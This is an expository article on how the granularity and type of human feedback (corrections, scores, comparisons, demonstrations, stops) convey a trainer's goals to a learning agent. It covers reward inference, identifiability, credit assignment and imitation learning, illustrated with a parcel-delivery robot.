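# Which Feedback Granularity Best Conveys a Trainer's Intent to a Learning Agent

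## Three channels for a trainer's intent

Feedback granularity is how much behaviour one piece of feedback refers to, which may be a single action, a few seconds of movement, a paragraph of an answer, or a whole attempt. It matters whenever a trainer cannot simply write down the behaviour they want, whether the learner is a patient relearning to walk, a robot or a language model. The trainer's intent includes what the learner should do in situations that never came up in training. Trainers mostly convey their intent by correcting single actions, by scoring finished attempts, or by saying which of two attempts is better.

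Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels from an office building's post room to the people who ordered them. On one run, it crosses the lobby on the right, passes close to a visitor on crutches, turns into the wrong corridor, doubles back, and delivers the parcel undamaged after six minutes.

With a correction, the trainer tells the robot to go further to the left in the lobby. The robot can work out where it went wrong and which way to change, but it learns nothing about the wrong corridor or why left was better. With a score, the trainer gives the run six out of ten. That number reflects the visitor, the detour and the intact parcel, so the robot cannot tell which of them lost it four points. With a comparison, the trainer plays back yesterday's run, which took eight minutes but kept well away from everyone, and prefers it to this one. The robot learns that something about yesterday's run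 made up for the extra two minutes, but not what it was or whether either run was good enough.

Two other signals often appear alongside these. In an action-level evaluation, the trainer judges one action without indicating a better one, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button as the robot passes the visitor. In a demonstration, the trainer shows the robot what to do without responding to its own behavior, for example by driving it through the building by remote control.

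In *APPLE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) let users tune a robot's navigation by rating its behaviour as it drove. This was easier for users than earlier versions of the method, which relied on demonstrations or corrective interventions and required them to take full control of a moving robot. In simulated and physical experiments, settings learned from ratings worked better than the navigation software's defaults. They could even work better than settings learned from demonstrations or interventions, so a signal that carries more information does not guarantee better learning.

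### What the word "granularity" runs together

"Fine-grained feedback" can mean feedback that covers a short stretch of behaviour, contains a lot of detail, or comes often. These properties vary independently, and published classifications mostly treat them separately. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions of feedback. One of them, temporal granularity, runs from a single state or action through segments and whole episodes to the learner's behaviour in general. In their example, the owner of a household robot that folds laundry might mark each action as right or wrong in an app, praise the way it folded one item, compare today's folding with last week's, or say that shirts should be hung instead of folded.

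Other dimensions in the same scheme describe the feedback's content. Feedback can evaluate, instruct or describe. It can concern one piece of behaviour or compare two, and the trainer can give it with two buttons, a ten-point scale or a continuous range. A thumbs-up for a single action is therefore fine-grained in time but coarse in content. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) likewise separates granularity from arity, its term for the number of instances the trainer judges together.

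A comparison, then, is a form of message and has no fixed length. Kaufmann and colleagues note that trainers most often compare segments, but early work also used comparisons of individual states and actions. The delivery robot's trainer could fill every cell of this table:

| | One action | A short clip | A whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Further left here" | A redrawn path across the lobby | A redrawn route for the entire run |
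| Evaluation | Thumbs down beside the visitor | Four out of ten for the lobby | Six out of ten for the run |
| Comparison | "Left would have been better than right here" | "Yesterday's lobby crossing was better" | "Yesterday's run was better" |

An experiment that tests comparisons of whole answers against marks for single steps changes both how much of the answer is judged and the kind of feedback given, so we cannot attribute its result to either change alone.

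*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics survey, divides the content of feedback into how to improve and how well the robot is doing, each with an absolute and a relative form. An absolute correction supplies the action to take ("steer to this heading"), while a relative one gives only a direction ("further left"). An absolute evaluation is a score, and a relative evaluation is a comparison. Narciss's taxonomy of feedback for human learners, as described in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), similarly separates knowledge of the result from knowledge of the correct response. The 2026 study dropped both categories because they suit tasks with clear correct answers, which essays lack. Correcting any learner likewise requires the trainer to have some idea of a better action.

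Feedback also varies in frequency. One trainer may comment on every action in one run out of ten, while another scores all ten runs but comments on no individual action. Metz and colleagues point out that when trainers can speak up whenever they like, silence can also count as tacit agreement. Sparse feedback may therefore convey more than the comments alone. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate dimension for whether people step in before, during or after a task.

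Papers use these terms differently. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) lists density and granularity as separate properties, but uses "granularity" for the amount of detail in a judgement, such as separate scores for correctness and format. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, complain that some authors use "feedback" to mean only evaluation and others use it to mean correction. They reserve the word for signals about past actions and call signals about future ones guidance. Kaufmann and colleagues also distinguish a correction made after the fact from an intervention during the run. After an intervention, nobody knows for certain what the robot would have done if left alone, so that half of the implied comparison has to be guessed.

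### Policies, rewards and credit

A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each situation, and it may involve chance. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) can count as an action, so a written answer is also a trajectory. A step label is a judgement on one step of the reasoning in an answer, and researchers call training on these labels process supervision.

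A reward is a number for taking a given action in a given situation, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, often with later ones discounted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, an engineer writes the reward function in advance. When the objective comes from a trainer instead, the learner often relies on a reward model, a function fitted to the feedback that predicts how good the trainer would find a behaviour. For comparisons, Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model:

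P(trainer prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's predicted returns for the two attempts. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the trainers' actual choices as probable as possible. Because each return is a sum over steps, a model fitted to judgements of whole attempts can still produce a value for every step, but these values are inferred, since the trainer never judged individual steps.

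The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the return it can expect from that situation on average. If runs through the goods entrance earn 8 and the robot's runs from the post room currently average 6, choosing the goods entrance has an advantage of 2. Once the robot nearly always goes that way, its average approaches 8 and the advantage shrinks towards zero, even though the action still earns 8.

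Approval from a person may behave in the same way. A trainer who praises a robot's progress and stops once it has learned the habit is giving something close to an advantage. Of two older methods, TAMER, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, treats human approval as the value of an action under the best possible policy, while COACH treats it as an advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

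Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for a result. A trainer who corrects a single action does much of this work for the learner. If the trainer instead scores the outcome or compares whole attempts, the learner has to do it alone, and the simplest methods do very little of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a basic rule for language models in which the learner subtracts a baseline from an answer's score and applies the result equally to every token in the answer. When an answer fails, this rule makes its sound steps less likely along with the faulty one.

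Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, judges a single mark at the end of an attempt to be crude but workable for shorter trajectories and increasingly uninformative for long ones. In one set-up on a software-engineering benchmark, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Finer feedback eases the problem, but Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people often find it tedious or impractical to give.

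### Target behaviour and goal

A trainer who corrects the robot in the lobby may want to convey a target behaviour, such as driving on the left in this lobby, or a goal, such as keeping clear of people. As long as visitors queue on the right, a robot that has learned the behaviour and one that has learned the goal will drive identically. If the reception desk and its queue move to the left-hand wall, the first robot will still drive on the left, while the second will keep clear of the queue.

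*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a well-known case. An agent trained on game levels that always had a coin at the end learned to reach the coin reliably. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still moved competently through the level but went to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the general point that several goals can be consistent with everything a learner does in training and can be told apart only in a different setting.

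This seems to favour conveying goals wherever possible, provided the learner ends up with the right reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, argues that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how behaviour reflects a goal, a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to yield the right behaviour under another, even when the two sets of dynamics are very similar.

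More feedback of the same kind may not help either. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the goal ambiguous if that environment never offers the relevant choice. If every corridor in the first building is carpeted, no correction, score or comparison given there can show how much the trainer minds wheel marks on parquet.

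A trainer's goals also matter when the agent cannot achieve the best behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates what a trainer wants from the signal that conveys it, and considers three forms that the trainer's goal can take: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. It illustrates the need for orderings with a small grid containing a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Similarly, a delivery robot that has learned only the ideal run doesn't know which alternatives are better when its route is blocked.

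Abel and colleagues also prove that some wants of each form cannot be expressed exactly as a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. One of their examples applies to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot may take the passenger lift up or down, but not both ways, and may always take the goods lift instead. A reward that makes the three permitted policies equally good must value the two lifts equally on the way up and equally on the way down, so it makes the forbidden policy equally good too. Lowering the reward for the passenger lift puts the forbidden policy last, but it also creates a preference among the permitted policies that the trainer does not have. Such a reward model can lose part of the trainer's intent whichever channel supplied the data.

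### Four tests of a channel

How well a channel conveys intent depends on which interpretations of the trainer's intent it rules out, how much data it needs, how accurately people use it, and whether the learner keeps behaving as intended after training. A channel can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

The most direct way to measure the information in feedback is by how much it rules out. If a trainer prefers yesterday's slow, careful run to today's faster one, that rules out every goal that today's run serves better, including "be as fast as possible". Larian and colleagues measure the volume of reward functions still compatible with all the feedback so far. Corrections can narrow down actions instead of goals. "Further left" does not specify an exact heading, so *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a relative correction as indicating a set of desirable actions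 rather than one exact action. A common formal model treats each of these signals as a choice the trainer makes among options.

The data a channel requires includes both the messages the trainer sends and the attempts the learner makes, and a channel can need few of one but many of the other. Messages of different types are also hard to compare. *MAVRL* (2026) allotted 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and a single demonstration in its grid-world experiments. Any ranking of channels for a fixed amount of feedback depends on how many messages of one type count as equal to one of another, and the trainer's time may be a fairer measure than the number of messages.

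A feedback channel that works well in theory can fail if people cannot use it accurately. Metz and colleagues' seven criteria for good feedback include precision, freedom from bias and the effort it takes to give. To score consistently, a person must keep a steady scale in mind, whereas a comparison supplies its own reference point. This is one reason Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give than ratings. The survey of dexterous manipulation adds that an evaluator only has to recognise good performance, not know how to produce it. Relative corrections require an intermediate level of knowledge. According to *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), the teacher does not need to know exactly how to act, but must still know which way a change would help. The best choice can also change during training. *Knowledge- and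 ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* lists the difficulty of the problem, the teacher's expertise and the learner's current performance among the factors that determine it.

Two kinds of trial test whether behaviour holds up. In a retention test, the feedback stops and the conditions stay the same. Motor-learning researchers use it because of the guidance hypothesis, the claim that frequent feedback helps during practice but makes learners depend on it. In a transfer test, the conditions change. Larian and colleagues generated 50 layouts for each of two simulated tasks, kept 10 of them out of the teaching, and measured how far the learned behaviour fell short of the best possible on those 10. The delivery robot could pass the retention test by crossing the old lobby faultlessly with no trainer present, but fail a transfer test by driving into the queue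 when the desk moves.

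## Theory: what each signal reveals about the goal

A learner that receives corrections, scores and comparisons needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice. The trainer has a set of options, each option corresponds to something the robot could do, and the trainer tends to pick options with a higher reward:

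P(trainer picks option c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

β measures how reliably the trainer picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Types of feedback differ in the set of options the trainer chooses from. In a comparison, the options are the two attempts the trainer sees. In a demonstration, they are all the attempts the trainer could have made, although nobody lists them. Someone who corrects a robot arm by pushing it chooses among all possible pushes, and the learner converts each push into a complete path by bending the original path smoothly around the pushed point. A trainer with a stop button can press it, which corresponds to the run so far followed by standing still, or leave it alone, which corresponds to the rest of the planned run. A stop therefore means that the trainer would rather have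 the robot stand still than carry on.

When nobody lists the options the trainer chose from, the learner has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong goal. For example, if a trainer demonstrates the long way round because they don't know about a side door, a learner that counts the door as an option will conclude that something is wrong with using it.

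At β = 0 the trainer picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more often. A negative β describes a trainer who tends to pick the worst option. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming a trainer who settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. The exponential rule is the most random pattern of choice with that average shortfall, so it assumes nothing further about which mistakes the trainer makes. The size of β also depends on the units of reward, because β multiplies the reward.

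The learner then infers the goal from the trainer's choice by raising the probability of every goal that made the choice likely and lowering the probability of the others. It can combine different types of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under each goal, with a separate β for each type, as long as the messages are independent once the goal is fixed.

Ratings fit this framework less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) tests six feedback types in simulation, including ratings, but it maps every possible rating of an attempt to that same attempt. The exponential rule depends only on the attempt's reward, so it cannot by itself explain why a trainer gives a six rather than an eight. *MAVRL* instead models a rating as the trainer's noisy impression of an attempt falling between two thresholds on a private scale. The thresholds may be unevenly spaced, and the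 learner has to estimate them along with the goal.

### The price of a wet floor

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the reward for a route is −(minutes taken + r × metres of wet floor), but does not know r. For the trainer, r is 4, so a metre of wet floor is as bad as four extra minutes. Three routes start at the post room, and one starts at the loading bay.

| Route | Start | Minutes | Metres of wet floor | Cost in general | Cost if r = 4 |
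|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Post room | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Post room | 6 | 2 | 6 + 2r | 14 |
| C | Post room | 7 | 1 | 7 + r | 11 |
| D | Loading bay | 5 | 1 | 5 + r | 9 |

If the trainer makes no mistakes, "A over B" means that 10 is less than 6 + 2r, so r is above 2. Suppose instead that the robot takes B and the trainer corrects it by redrawing the route as A, which they consider the best of A, B and C. The correction also puts A ahead of C, so 10 is less than 7 + r and r is above 3. A demonstration from the post room would also show A and give the same limit. A demonstration from the loading bay would reveal nothing about r, because D is the only route there.

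To get an upper limit, the trainer has to compare routes with different starting points. "D over A" means 5 + r is less than 10, so r is below 5. The range is now 3 to 5, and no other ordering of these four routes can narrow it.

A score can narrow r further. If the trainer scores B at 14 minutes, then 6 + 2r = 14 and r is exactly 4. If that score may be off by 2 minutes either way, B's true value is between 12 and 16, which again leaves r between 3 and 5. So an imprecise score of one route can reveal as much as every possible comparison of all four. This works only because the trainer scores in minutes. A score of "six out of ten" would not limit r until the robot had worked out the trainer's scale.

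Finally, suppose the trainer stops the robot on route B at the edge of the wet patch, with two minutes and two metres to go. Standing still avoids the water but leaves the parcel undelivered. If an undelivered parcel is as bad as u extra minutes, the stop implies that 2r is greater than u. A robot that knows u is 5 can therefore infer that r is above 2.5. Without knowing either number, it learns only the inequality.

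All these limits become probabilistic when the trainer can make mistakes. At β = 0.5, a trainer with r = 4 picks A over B 88% of the time, and one with r = 1 does so 27% of the time. Seeing the trainer pick A therefore raises the odds of r = 4 over r = 1 by a factor of about three, but does not rule out r = 1.

### Five messages and unlimited messages

Larian and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning from one unknown weight to several. In their model, reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and metres, and the learner has to find the weights. Each error-free message gives one or more inequalities that the weights must satisfy. The weights that satisfy all of them form the feasible reward region, whose volume is the measure of ambiguity described earlier. In the route example, the region is the range from 3 to 5.

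The first test used five randomly drawn messages of each feedback type in a small grid world with two kinds of cell. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible goals, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops, because a demonstration ranks the chosen action above every alternative at each step. Ten steps with four possible moves each give thirty inequalities, while a message of any other type gives one. Part of the advantage therefore comes from counting a whole demonstration as one message, although it takes the trainer far more work than one judgement.

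Where corrections rank also depends on how the model interprets them. Larian and colleagues take a correction to mean only that the new path is better than the original. In that case, the learner can infer from a change of B to A that r is above 2, just as it could from the comparison "A over B". The stronger limit of 3 follows only if the learner assumes that the trainer also considered C and rejected it.

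With unlimited feedback, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration ranks the best attempt above others from the same starting point, but never ranks two inferior attempts against each other. Corrections can rank inferior attempts, but only if they start in the same place. A stop compares a run with its earlier part, so it gives no information about features absent from the run. Comparisons can pair any two attempts, which is how "D over A" gave an upper limit on r that no demonstration or correction could.

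The model treats every demonstration, correction and stop as one or more comparisons, so in the limit, the complete set of comparisons reveals everything the other types could. Comparisons reveal strictly more than another type only if they add at least one ranking that the other type does not imply. When the other type is corrections, this requires at least two starting points.

A trainer may never send enough messages for comparisons to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 20 messages, with 100 random samples for each, and demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. Comparisons came close from about 15 messages onwards, while corrections and stops levelled off with much larger regions. These results are consistent with comparisons eventually overtaking demonstrations, but that did not happen within 20 messages. Jeon and colleagues let the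 learner choose its own questions in grids of coloured cells and similarly found that demonstrations were most informative at first, while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning the reward.

Larian and colleagues also found a case where stops worked better than comparisons. In a simulated world with lava, entering the lava had a weight of −8, being next to it −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05. When messages were drawn at random, goals learned from stops led to better behaviour in new layouts than goals learned from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, so they concerned the most important feature. Two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons involved only minor differences. A person who sees danger coming may therefore convey more by pressing a stop button than by answering poorly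 chosen questions.

### Why one environment may not be enough

If every route through a building crosses exactly one metre of wet floor, changing r changes every route's penalty by the same amount, so no choice between routes can reveal the change. Similarly, choices between carpeted corridors could not show how much the trainer minds marks on parquet. Larian and colleagues' theorem attributes such gaps to changes in the weights that do not affect how any two attempts in the environment compare. A second environment can reveal such a change if it allows two attempts that the new weights would rank differently.

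The theorem covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops, all of which are relative. An exact score on a known scale would avoid the problem in this building. If the trainer scores route C at 11, then 7 + r = 11 and r is 4, even if all the other routes also cross a metre of water.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers sampled 200 six-cell layouts and worked out what the full set of optimal demonstrations in each would reveal. Even with unlimited feedback, some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin wedge while others left a large region. Their teaching algorithm first picks environments that expose different inequalities, then picks messages within them. In the 6-by-6 grid world, the goal it taught produced the best possible behaviour in every held-out layout with every type of feedback. Random teaching with the same number of messages did not achieve this. In the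 lava world, the algorithm needed an average of 5.5 environments for demonstrations and 12 for stops.

These results show what a near-ideal teacher could achieve. The algorithm has the true weights and can compute in advance which inequality each message will produce. A human trainer usually cannot know the weights or predict the inequalities, and may not know which situations the robot has yet to see.

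### When reward is not a weighted sum

Larian and colleagues assume that the learner already represents every relevant feature. If it doesn't, even an accurate message can mislead it. Suppose the trainer prefers A to D because D passes a room where an exam is in progress. A robot that represents only minutes and water will conclude that r is above 5. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) likewise notes that corrections are hard to interpret when the robot cannot represent what the person cares about.

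Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop the weighted sum and allow any reward for any step. They ask what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined. Even if the learner knows the exact total reward of every possible attempt, it may not know where in the attempt the reward arose. A robot could earn the same total for entering the right corridor as for reaching the door at the end.

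If the trainer's mistakes follow the exponential rule exactly, unlimited comparisons of short clips, which may be as short as a single step, determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparisons of whole attempts leave the same uncertainty as exact totals, and also leave unknown a constant that could be added to every total. Shorter clips therefore reveal more about the goal in this setting, and the advantage comes from their length, since the trainer makes comparisons in both cases.

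Optimal demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source does, because they are compatible with every reward that makes the same actions best. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations, like most other sources, are still enough if the learner only needs to behave optimally in the environment where it was taught. The ambiguity matters once the environment changes, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, outside very narrow domains, learning from demonstrated behaviour will never be free of ambiguity in practice.

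In practice, different types of feedback also leave different gaps. *MAVRL* fitted a neural network, which is not restricted to weighted sums, to feedback in a 10-by-10 grid. With two demonstrations, the network's reward estimates had low uncertainty along the demonstrated paths but high uncertainty across large areas elsewhere. With 256 comparisons, the network covered more of the grid but could overvalue squares that many runs happened to pass through. With 128 ratings, it found the goal square but learned little about the squares around it.

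### Comparing attempts with different starting points

The upper limit on r depended on "D over A", which compares a run from the loading bay with a run from the post room. The robot assumed that the trainer was judging total cost, but the trainer might be judging how well each run went given where it started. A and D are each the best route from their starting point, so such a trainer would rate them equally and, if forced to pick, would choose each about half the time. A robot that expects judgements of total cost would take this even split to mean that the two routes cost the same, and would wrongly infer that r is 5.

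Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the second standard regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not hit yet, and another shows the car escaping an almost certain crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. In a simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's preferences between clips better than total reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. However, the model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

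The two standards agree when both attempts start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the shared start matters because the value of the starting situation appears in both regrets and cancels out. A cautious learner could therefore compare only runs that start in the same place. But in Larian and colleagues' model, unlimited comparisons would then produce the same inequalities as unlimited corrections, so comparisons would lose their advantage.

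Short clips help to locate reward within an attempt, but clips of equal length can hide whether the attempt should end sooner or later. Knox and colleagues consider a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. If every step gave +1 instead, the totals of two ten-step clips would both rise by 20, so a trainer who compares total reward would make the same choice between them. But the best behaviour would change from reaching the goal as fast as possible to avoiding it forever. Comparing finished attempts of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards.

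### Trainers who make mistakes

Under the error-free model, one mistake can permanently rule out the true goal. If the trainer accidentally picks B over A, the robot concludes that r is below 2 and discards the correct value of 4. With a finite β, the robot treats the choice as inconclusive evidence, which later messages can outweigh.

Mistakes can be informative. Suppose the trainer makes the same two choices many times and picks A over B 88% of the time and A over C 62% of the time. If the exponential rule holds, only r = 4 and β = 0.5 fit both figures. An error-free trainer would pick A every time and reveal only that r is above 3. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons with this kind of error reveal the sizes of differences in reward, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on repeated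 judgments of the same pair.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, although the medical choice matters much more. Preference datasets also tend to contain only one judgement of each pair, so the learner usually has no frequencies to learn from. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only rankings of answers can always find the language model a developer would most prefer, because such an algorithm cannot weigh a large improvement on one question against small losses on others.

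Their remedy is to ask how much an improvement is worth. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five people stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They said this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, though the test favours the model trained on amounts because amounts are what it measures. In the route example, "A is better than B by four minutes" would give r = 4 from a single comparison.

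Even if the exponential rule is right, the learner may assume the wrong β. Suppose again that the trainer accidentally picks B over A. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 considers this choice about six times more likely if r is 1 than if it is 4. At β = 5, the ratio is about 485 million, and the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that after a mistake, the probability of the observed choice under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the trainer makes no mistakes, a β that is too low still leaves the true goal among those that fit best. The paper therefore recommends guessing a low β when in doubt.

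In their simulations, demonstrations revealed more about the goal when the trainer was reliable, but comparisons revealed more when the trainer was unreliable, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator has many options and often picks one that reveals little. In a comparison, the learner can limit the choice to two attempts that would help it identify the goal. The advantage that Larian and colleagues found for demonstrations with five messages may therefore not hold for a trainer who struggles to control the robot.

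People may also be more reliable with some types of feedback than others. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Estimating β separately for each type improved learning from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which type to request, because a wrong β also leads it to request the wrong feedback. However, they had to give people a known goal to estimate β, and a trainer's own goal is not known in advance.

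A separate β for each type of feedback cannot correct for every kind of mistake. In simulations of biased trainers, it helped with trainers who ignored long-term consequences, but not with trainers who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. More recent results from *MAVRL* suggest that wrong assumptions about a trainer's reliability also harm learning from some types of feedback more than others. In a grid with a cliff, the simulated trainer's reliability differed from what the learner assumed. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible, this mismatch lowered performance from 80 to 15 with demonstrations alone and from 59 to 47 with comparisons alone.

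## Theory: how much practice each signal demands

A signal can be enough to identify the goal eventually but still require too many attempts. Counting bits gives a first lower limit on how much feedback the learner needs. Suppose a task has 50 steps with four possible actions at each. Naming the right action at one step gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so corrections for a whole attempt can carry 100 bits. A pass/fail mark or a choice between two attempts carries at most 1 bit, and a score out of ten carries at most 3.3. If every sequence of 50 actions is equally likely to be the right one, the learner needs at least 100 pass/fail marks to find it, because each mark can at best halve the possibilities. If only the exact sequence passes, the learner will need far more, because each failure rules out just one sequence.

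These figures are upper limits, and a message carries less when the learner could have predicted it. A robot that passes 99% of its attempts gets only about 0.08 bits from each mark, on average. Corrections can also repeat each other. If a trainer either always keeps left or always keeps right, the first correction reveals which, and the other 49 add nothing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that longer demonstrations contain more information but need not lower the learner's error rate per step, because the steps within one attempt depend on each other. This can happen even when the learner has only two candidate policies.

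Other bits have nothing to do with what the trainer wants. When two corridors are equally good, a trainer who names the right action must still pick one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) observes that a learner can match an expert's results without copying such arbitrary choices. A single bit can also convey only intent, as when the trainer fails an otherwise perfect run because the robot crossed a wet floor.

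### One score for every action

The language-model rule described earlier, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, is a policy-gradient method. These methods are the standard way to learn from a score, and their basic update is:

change in policy ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the score and b is the baseline, such as the average score so far. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one action more likely in its situation, and the same factor, R − b, multiplies every term.

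The update is still right on average, because a helpful action turns up more often in attempts that score well, but it is noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update for each token into a part due to that token's own contribution to the score and a part due to the contributions of all the other tokens.

Suppose each of 50 steps independently adds or subtracts one point at random. One step's contribution has a variance of 1, and the other 49 together have a variance of 49, so the noise is typically seven times as large as the signal. With 200 steps it is about 14 times as large. Averaging over attempts reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so a task four times as long needs about four times as many attempts to judge any one action equally well. Zhang similarly estimates that, with a pass/fail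 reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn. Better baselines reduce the noise, and *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) sped up learning with baselines that depend on the action.

Many language-model developers use a variant called GRPO, in which the baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts score the same, the update is zero. A learner that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight about 92% of the time and learn nothing from them. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on tasks that the learner sometimes passes and sometimes fails. But scores are therefore least useful on the hardest tasks,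 where a correction could still improve every failed attempt.

### Copying and compounding errors

A trainer who can name the right action may do so in a demonstration or in response to the learner's attempts, but demonstrations only cover situations that the trainer gets into.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how errors can compound when a learner copies demonstrations. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the demonstrated situations, and an attempt lasts T steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step. The learner could make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. That mistake may take it somewhere no demonstration covered, where it may get every remaining step wrong, for a penalty of up to T. The expected extra penalty is therefore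 at most T × ε × T, or εT², and in some tasks it does grow this fast.

For example, suppose a corridor has two lanes and the trainer always drives in the left one. A robot could learn "stay in your current lane", which fits every demonstration. If it slips into the other lane once in 1,000 steps, it will stay there until it slips again. Over 50 steps, it spends an average of 1.2 steps in the wrong lane. Over 100 steps, the average is 4.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps in the wrong lane.

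DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy:

1. The trainer demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a policy to the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task with this policy, mistakes included.
3. The trainer names the action they would have taken in each situation the learner got into.
4. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole set.
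5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a final check.

The first time the robot strays into the right lane, the trainer answers "move left". The rule "stay in your current lane" no longer fits the data, but "drive in the left lane" does. If the robot still slips once in 1,000 steps, each slip now lasts only one step. The average number of steps in the wrong lane falls to 0.05 over a 50-step drive and 0.1 over a 100-step drive, so it grows in proportion to the drive's length.

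In general, the extra cost with corrections is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the trainer takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit for copying is 10. If a wrong action adds at most 2, the limit with corrections is 0.2. But if one wrong turn sends the robot down a flight of stairs and ruins the rest of the run, u is about 100 and the limit is 10, the same as for copying.

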